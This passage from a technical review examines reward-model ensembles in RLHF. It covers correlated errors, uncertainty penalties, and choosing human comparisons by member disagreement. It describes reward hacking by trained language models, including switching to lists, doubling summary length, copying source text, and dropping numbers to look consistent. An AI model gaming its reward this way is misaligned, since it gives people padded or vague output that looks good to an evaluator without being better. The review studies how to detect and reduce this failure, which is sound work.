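The mean did at least as well as the worst-case rule here, which seems to conflict with Coste and colleagues' results. A likely reason is that the language model chose among only 64 answers, rather than 12,500. It therefore had far fewer chances to find an answer that a single member badly overrates, so pessimism had less to prevent but still had a downside. The pessimistic rules did slightly better for the smallest summarization models, whose errors are probably larger.

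Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further from its starting point and led to more visible hacking. The next table gives the larger reward model's average score for the assistant after training on the smallest reward models. A lower KL penalty allows more optimization.

| KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
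| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

All three columns eventually decline, but the pretraining ensemble declines after more optimization and from a higher peak. With the largest reward models, scores in every column were still rising at a penalty of 0.025. These scores may be too favorable, because the judge was trained on the same human data as the models it judged and could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation of the largest models with PaLM 2, a separate language model not trained on this data. Ensembles again did better than single models, but this evaluation also showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

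### Why pretraining seeds matter

Reward models fine-tuned from the same language model all start with the same features, as do classifiers built on one pretrained network. If each model is pretrained with a different seed, the features can differ, partly because each model starts from different weights and partly because it trains on a different sample of text.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured the effect by using one reward model to choose the best of 64 summaries and scoring its choice with the others. The model that made the choice, which had 3 billion parameters, gave it an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave it 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave it 2.35. If the separately pretrained models are closer to the truth, the model that chose overrated its choice by 0.53. The models that shared its pretraining repeated a little over half of that error,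 so comparing their scores could not reveal the shared part.

Given the same 16 summaries, two models with different pretraining chose the same one 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two models with the same pretraining. Random choices would match about 6% of the time. As reinforcement learning progressed, the models agreed less on how to rank the new answers, and the drop was larger for models with different pretraining. So an ensemble of this kind detects some of what goes wrong during optimization. Gleave and Irving had already suspected that shared pretraining was the cause when their ensemble of reward models failed to choose useful questions for people to answer.

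### Errors that every member shares

Different pretraining still left errors in common. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the trained language models' answers had changed dramatically, and found several that the ensemble did not prevent:

- The assistant began to answer in lists. About 8% of the answers in the human data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, the share was about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
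- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest passage they shared with the original post also doubled. People had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. A vague summary is easier to keep consistent with its source.

Two of the three exaggerate something real. People slightly preferred longer summaries, but the comparisons didn't test whether they would like one twice as long. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. The members can then agree closely and all be wrong, as when every CoinRun agent runs past the coin.

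Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint from August 2026, analyze how much shared error limits an ensemble. Their starting point is the earlier formula for correlated errors, in a form that makes the limit visible. For $J$ members whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and average pairwise correlation $\rho$, the variance of the ensemble's mean error is

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

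With $J = 5$ members and a correlation of $\rho = 0.6$, the variance of the ensemble's mean is $\sigma^2(0.2 + 0.8\times 0.6) = 0.68\sigma^2$, the same as for about $1/0.68 \approx 1.5$ independent members. As $J$ grows, the first term goes to zero and the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$, so the variance never falls below $0.6\sigma^2$.

The expected disagreement, measured as the variance between members, is

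$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

or $0.32\sigma^2$ in the same example. The two quantities always add up to $\sigma^2$, as Krogh and Vedelsby's identity requires. If the errors become more correlated, the ensemble's own error grows and its disagreement shrinks, which makes the ensemble look more reliable as it becomes less so.

The correlation in this example is realistic. Afrin and Shihab estimated the correlations between the errors of four existing reward models and found that an ensemble of the four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. However, they estimated the errors by comparing the four with another learned model, whose own mistakes can make them look more correlated than they are.

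### Scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose all five members give every list two extra points. Perhaps lists really are that much better, or perhaps all five members overrate them by two points. The scores are the same in both cases, and so are the disagreement and anything else one could calculate from them. Afrin and Shihab state this generally. Let $q(y)$ be the true quality of an answer and $e_i(y)$ the error of member $i$, so that the member's score is $q(y) + e_i(y)$. For any function $h(y)$ that averages to zero over the answers,

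$$q(y) + e_i(y) = \big(q(y)+h(y)\big) + \big(e_i(y)-h(y)\big)$$

On the right side, the true qualities and the shared error are different, but the scores are the same. Telling the two cases apart requires additional assumptions or an outside *anchor*, such as a human judgment or a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The preprint is recent, but readers can check this part with one line of algebra.

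A learned anchor also has errors. If we measure each member's error by subtracting the anchor's score from the member's, the anchor's error enters every measurement equally and looks like an error the members share. Afrin and Shihab show that using two anchors removes this distortion if the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors. Such anchors may be hard to find. Two held-out reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no program can check the answers and developers most need a reward model.

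They also bound the damage from searching. Suppose the ensemble picks the best of $K$ answers by its mean score, and large errors are rare enough to meet a condition called sub-Gaussian, which includes normally distributed errors. If the members' scores have a correct common zero, the expected amount by which the ensemble overrates its choice is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

where $v$ equals $\text{Var}(\bar e)$ for normal errors. The expected loss in quality, compared with the best of the $K$ answers, is at most twice this amount. The table gives the bound on overrating for normal errors.

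| Ensemble | Best of 64 | Best of 12,500 |
|---|---|---|
| One member | $2.9\sigma$ | $4.3\sigma$ |
| Five members, correlation 0.6 | $2.4\sigma$ | $3.6\sigma$ |
| Unlimited members, correlation 0.6 | $2.2\sigma$ | $3.4\sigma$ |
| Five independent members | $1.3\sigma$ | $1.9\sigma$ |

Making the errors less correlated would therefore help much more than adding members. But these numbers are upper bounds, and the actual overrating may be much smaller. The $\sqrt{\log K}$ rate is known to be exact only for the largest error among the answers, when errors are independent and normally distributed. The bound also does not apply to the worst-case rule, or to reinforcement learning in which changes to the language model make the reward model less accurate.

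In the preprint's main test on real data, five reward models chose among 32 answers that a very small language model wrote for each of 120 math problems. Averaged over all possible choices of members, an ensemble of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model did, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8. The mean of all five was right on 10.0% of the problems and the worst-case rule on 10.8%, a difference well within chance. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so every rule failed on most of the problems it could have gotten right. The test used a single task and a weak language model, so it could easily have missed a real difference between the rules.

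### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of five reward models scores every answer five times, and a pretraining ensemble also needs five rounds of pretraining. A developer could use the same resources for one larger reward model instead. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarization test, a pretraining ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models won 85.0% of comparisons, about the same as a single 3-billion-parameter model (85.3%). An ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models won 72.1%, well below the 79.2% of a single 770-million-parameter model. So one larger model can be the better choice, at least when the ensemble's members are small.

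Ensemble members can share most of the network, so that each extra member adds very little computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a reward model with three scoring heads on one shared backbone. In its experiments, with a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, ordinary reinforcement learning eventually lowered the gold score, and the three-headed model counteracted this decline. But the heads all use the same features, so they are likely to share errors, as the value functions with shared weights may have done in the mazes.

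Another option is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Zhai and colleagues applied to ensembles of reward models in 2023. Each member keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, two rank-8 matrices have 65,536 weights in total, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix, so five members add only 2% to the layer's size. Unlike heads on a fixed backbone, the members can adjust features throughout the network. But they still share one pretrained model, and each member has to score every answer.

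Weight averaging reduces the compute needed for scoring to that of one model. In WARM, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, the developer fine-tunes several reward models and averages their weights into a single network. Because this network produces only one score, the developer can no longer detect disagreement among the members or use it to penalize uncertainty. Averaging also works poorly for separately pretrained networks, because hidden units in the same position may serve different functions. WARM therefore cannot easily use the pretraining diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. Eisenstein and colleagues note that both LoRA ensembles and weight averaging had been tried only with members that share the same pretraining.

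### Newer ways to penalize uncertainty

Instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward, a developer can limit how far uncertain scores may change the language model. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, do this by multiplying the usual KL term by the variance $\sigma^2(x,y)$ of the reward estimate:

$$r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

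If two answers have the same score but one has four times the variance, the penalty for making the uncertain one more likely is four times as large. Banerjee and colleagues prove, for a simplified version with independent normal errors, that this weighting never increases the risk that the final policy is worse than the starting one.

Their only test with an ensemble used ten reward models to train GPT-2, a small, old language model. They trained 80 policies with the new penalty and 80 with the ordinary one, and judged them with a larger reward model. The average reward was statistically the same, 0.34 and 0.31, but the variance between policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share that did worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%.

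Their tests on larger language models provide weaker evidence. A prompted language model gave each answer a range of plausible scores. The training reward was a random draw from that range and the "true" reward was its midpoint, so the range described the error perfectly and there was no systematic error to exploit. The variance also changes the overall strength of the penalty. On a scale of 1 to 100, a range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, so in the formula above the penalty for that answer is 33 times the ordinary one. Unless the ordinary penalty has the same average strength, some of the added stability could come from policies staying closer to where they started.

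Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look for unreliable scores with a single reward model. In the training method they use, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, so an error that flips the sign pushes the language model in the wrong direction. They calculate how much the weights of the final scoring layer would have to change to flip the sign:

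$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}$$

Here $A_j$ is the advantage of answer $j$, $h_j$ contains its features in the reward model, and $\bar h$ is the average of these features over the group. The method multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$. If $\epsilon = 0.1$, an answer with $\Delta_j = 0.25$ keeps 60% of its advantage, while the advantage of an answer with $\Delta_j = 0.05$ changes sign.

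Their comparison included the uncertainty-weighted ensemble from Coste and colleagues. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat human-written or other reference answers, according to the gold model.

| Task and language model | Before training | Plain training | Ensemble penalty | Sign method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
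| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than plain training on all four summarization tests. On the instruction tests, plain training made the language models worse. The ensemble prevented most or all of that damage but did not clearly improve the models.

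This is a poor result for ensembles, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage. To keep the total size similar, Ono and colleagues gave the ensemble three members that were each smaller than the single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that, for small models, having more members does not make up for their smaller size. Member size is not the whole explanation, however, because the ensemble still did poorly on the first summarization test with larger reward models. The ensemble's results for the two largest language models and for both instruction tests also come from single training runs.

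The sign method's results also need some caution. Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method by its win rate under the gold model, which a developer without a gold model could not do. The method also needed a KL penalty, since the gold score collapsed when the penalty was very small. $\Delta_j$ measures how sensitive a score is to changes in one reward model, so it can miss a confident mistake. If the reward model consistently gives lists much higher scores, a list's advantage will be large, its sign will be hard to flip, and training will keep rewarding lists.

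## Does asking people where the members disagree resolve the ambiguity?

If every reward model in an ensemble overrates lists, their scores cannot reveal the mistake, but a person who compares a list with a better paragraph can. However, Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that 100,000 comparisons of text summaries, at five minutes each, would take over four years of full-time work. An ensemble could reduce this work by showing which questions are worth asking.

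### How one question can remove half of the rules

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced *query by committee* in 1992. In this method, the developer asks for labels on the inputs where the members disagree most. Lee and colleagues choose between the heads of DivDis this way, and the person who picked one of two rewards in CoinRun answered a similar question.

Suppose every cow in the source data is brown, has an ear tag and stands on grass, while every camel is pale, has no tag and stands on sand. Four rules then fit the data perfectly. For each of four new pictures of cows, the table shows how each rule classifies it and how many rules remain if a person labels only that picture.

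| Picture of a cow | Animal rule | Background rule | Coat rule | Tag rule | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, tag, on grass | cow | cow | cow | cow | 4 |
| Brown, no tag, on grass | cow | cow | cow | camel | 3 |
| Pale, tag, on sand | cow | camel | camel | cow | 2 |
| Brown, no tag, on sand | cow | camel | cow | camel | 2 |

Labeling the first picture removes no rules because all four agree on it. Labeling the third removes the background and coat rules, and labeling the fourth then removes the tag rule. If all four rules are equally likely beforehand, an even split gives 1 bit of information, a split of three to one gives 0.81 bits, and agreement gives none. If every picture split the remaining rules evenly, ten answers would be enough to choose among 1,024 rules.

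Asking people about the cases where the members disagree resolves the ambiguity only if the answers are correct and the right rule is among the members. Afrin and Shihab point out that disagreement cannot reveal an error that all members share, so the developer would not know to ask about it. Asking random questions can reveal such errors. If the members share an error on 5% of the candidate questions, 60 questions chosen at random have a 95% chance of including at least one of those.

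### Choosing which clips to show

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used an ensemble to choose which questions to ask the people training its agents. The agents controlled simulated robots or played Atari games without seeing the true reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip in which better things happened. The ensemble's three reward predictors, each trained on its own resample of these answers, together supplied the agents' reward.

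To choose the next questions, the algorithm drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it would show. Each predictor estimated the probability that a person would prefer the first clip, and the algorithm kept the pairs whose estimates had the highest variance.

With 700 human answers per task, the robot agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, which took less than an hour to collect.

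It is less clear how much the choice of questions contributed. Christiano and colleagues tested this by replacing the chosen pairs with random ones, using answers computed from the true reward. They report that choosing pairs by variance made performance worse in some tasks. According to Gleave and Irving, it improved efficiency in about three quarters of the tasks.

The timing of people's answers also mattered. If all the answers came from the start of training, the predictors learned only part of the reward. In *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the same rally repeated forever. Asking about the agent's current behavior can therefore help even if the developer picks the clips at random.

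### No gain for language reward models

Gleave and Irving tested the same idea on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Each ensemble member started from the same pretrained language model, which had 417 million parameters in the main test, and received a new random final layer. They fine-tuned each member's whole network. To resample the data, they gave each comparison a random weight of 0 or 2, separately for each member.

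The algorithm was given the labels of 4,096 of about 93,000 comparisons. To choose each one, it drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one estimated to be most informative. Gleave and Irving tried picking the comparison with the highest variance between members, the one with the least confident prediction, and the one that a randomly chosen member scored highest. None of these methods led to significantly higher accuracy than choosing comparisons at random.

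To find out why, they trained a separate reward model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They could then measure each ensemble's error exactly and compare it with the variance between members. The rank correlation was only 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Even then, the variance explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Resampling made no significant difference.

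The averaged predictions were well calibrated, so they indicated roughly how often the ensemble would be wrong, but not which comparisons it would get wrong. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning such a model reduces the number of labels needed but keeps the members similar. Gleave and Irving did not test this explanation by pretraining several models. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that separately pretrained reward models differ more, which supports the explanation, but they did not use those models to choose questions.

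The test may also have been unfavorable to active selection. The algorithm could choose only from existing pairs of summaries, and new pairs might have been more informative. Gleave and Irving also note that random selection may work unusually well on a task as narrow as summarization.

### Large savings with simulated judges

Two years later, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) reported a much better result in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. For each prompt, a small language model, Gemini Nano, generated 100 answers, and the algorithm chose two to compare. The algorithm's reward model was an epistemic neural network made of ten small heads on Gemini Nano's frozen features. A separate reward model, built on the larger Gemini Pro, replaced the human judge.

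Their best method was *double Thompson sampling*. It picks a head at random and takes the answer that head scores highest, then keeps picking heads until one scores a different answer highest. It needed about 3,000 comparisons to match the quality that ordinary sampling reached with 30,000.

Choosing the pair with the highest variance worked very well at first but later fell far behind. Suppose all the heads score one answer 8, but some score another answer 1 and others score it 3. Asking people to compare the second answer with another could resolve that disagreement without changing which answer is best. Double Thompson sampling mostly avoids such questions because it compares answers that at least one head scores highest. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, a theoretical paper from 2025, likewise recommends asking about the reward differences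 that matter most for improving the policy.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) returned to choosing the pair of answers with the highest variance, while also training the language model. It used a model with 9 billion parameters, 16 answers per prompt, and 100 reward heads with fixed random priors. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." The pair with the lowest was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, so asking people to compare them would be a waste of time.

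With fewer than 20,000 simulated comparisons, Asghari and colleagues' method matched ordinary training on 200,000. But their method updated the language model after every batch, while ordinary training collected all its comparisons from the starting model. They report that updating the model and choosing the questions each helped greatly, so the tenfold reduction is not due to the ensemble alone. They also predict a thousandfold reduction at one million comparisons, but this extrapolates far beyond the experiment. Updating the model may also explain why choosing questions by variance worked better here than in 2024, since the candidate answers kept improving and fewer questions were about poor ones.

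Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, chose among answers from 30 language models, with another large language model as the judge. Their two new methods use an ensemble's uncertainty to find pairs in which one answer might be much better than the other. The paper reports results at least as good as those of fixed selection rules, with as little as one-sixth of the labeled data.

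*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, also from 2026, instead recommends asking about answers that are nearly tied. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information one comparison gives about the difference between two scores is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first answer wins. This is 0.25 for a tie and 0.045 for a difference of 3 points, so the tie is more than five times as informative. The two recommendations serve different purposes, since near-ties help a reward model measure small differences, while pairs with a large gap clearly show the language model what to imitate and what to avoid.

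### Why the results differ

Two other results from 2026 are less encouraging. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimization, generating new answers during training. They selected the prompts on which the language model was least certain, then the pairs of answers with the largest estimated difference in reward. This brought no consistent gain over random pairs and made each round of labeling and training take about 20 times as long. It did help one model, Gemma-2B, whose general abilities collapsed in some runs when random pairs were used to train it to be harmless. They tested only this method, which does not use an ensemble, so the result does not directly concern disagreement between members.

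*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares methods for learning rewards in simulated robot tasks. The main experiments used labels computed from the true reward. In an additional test with labels from crowd workers, no method did better with questions it selected than with random ones.

| Source | Judge | Compared with | Effect of choosing questions |
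|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | True reward | Random pairs | Mostly helped, sometimes hurt |
| Gleave and Irving | People | Random existing pairs | No significant gain |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Reward model | Pairs sampled from the starting model | About a tenth of the labels |
| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model | Training on answers from the starting model | Under a tenth of the labels, partly from updating |
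| Melikidze and colleagues | Language model | Fixed selection rules | As little as a sixth of the labels |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and language models | Random new pairs | No consistent gain |
| *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* | Crowd workers | Random pairs | No gain |

None of the large savings came from tests in which people answered the chosen questions. The simulated judges in Dwaracherla et al. and Asghari et al. score every answer and draw their choices from the Bradley–Terry model, which the learner also fits. People may want different things or use different criteria, and then no single score explains their choices. Noise alone does not distinguish people from simulated judges, because the one in Dwaracherla et al. was also noisy. It gave the same answer to a repeated question only 62% of the time on average, compared with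 50% for coin flips.

The pool of possible questions also differed. Gleave and Irving's algorithm chose from 16 existing pairs at a time, whereas 100 new answers to a prompt can form 4,950 pairs. New answers aren't enough, however, since Oh and colleagues also used them. Oh and colleagues suggest that even random pairs are informative when all the candidates come from the current language model.

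The successful experiments also used a different measure of success. Gleave and Irving measured accuracy on all kinds of held-out comparisons, but Dwaracherla and colleagues measured how good the selected answers were. A reward model can get better at finding the best answer without becoming much more accurate on ordinary pairs.

Similarity between members cannot be the whole explanation either, because the heads in Dwaracherla and colleagues' ensemble shared all their features, while Gleave and Irving's members could each adjust the entire network. Training did give the heads another source of variety by penalizing each one for moving away from its own random starting weights. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which factor mattered most, but a developer who plans to ask people should not count on the savings measured with simulated judges.

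### Questions that an answer cannot settle

Disagreement between members is meant to separate a lack of knowledge from noise in people's answers, but members can also disagree because they have fitted that noise differently. Suppose people are evenly divided between two summaries, but one member predicts that 30% prefer the first and another predicts 70%. The ensemble flags this comparison as uncertain, although a single answer provides only 0.12 bits of information about which member is right. Even after 100 answers, the estimated share has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If people are divided because they want different things, more answers will measure the division but will not make one summary better for everyone.

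Noise is an even greater problem for methods that use a single model's confidence. Gleave and Irving think picking the least confident prediction failed in their test because it favors comparisons where people's answers are close to random.

People may also be unable to judge the behavior the members disagree about. Christiano and colleagues let people answer "can't tell" and left those comparisons out of the training data, so the predictors learned nothing from them. In the game *Qbert*, their agent failed to get past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

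A confident wrong answer is worse than no answer because it can favor the wrong ensemble member. Gleave and Irving describe earlier work in which a language model trained on 60,000 comparisons learned to summarize articles by copying their opening sentences. The earlier researchers thought that people under time pressure had preferred copied text because it was an easy sign of accuracy. In the example with four rules, someone who mistakes the pale cow on sand for a camel would remove the animal rule and keep the background rule. Similarly, an engineer could miss a subtle bug. If one member predicts whether the code works and another predicts what the engineer will say, they will disagree about the buggy code, so it is the right code to ask about, but the engineer's answer will favor the wrong member.

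Asghari and colleagues expect such cases to become more common as AI systems' answers grow more complex. They suggest having an AI system explain why one answer is better, so that a person only has to check the explanation. This would help if explanations are easier to judge than answers, but their experiments did not test whether they are.
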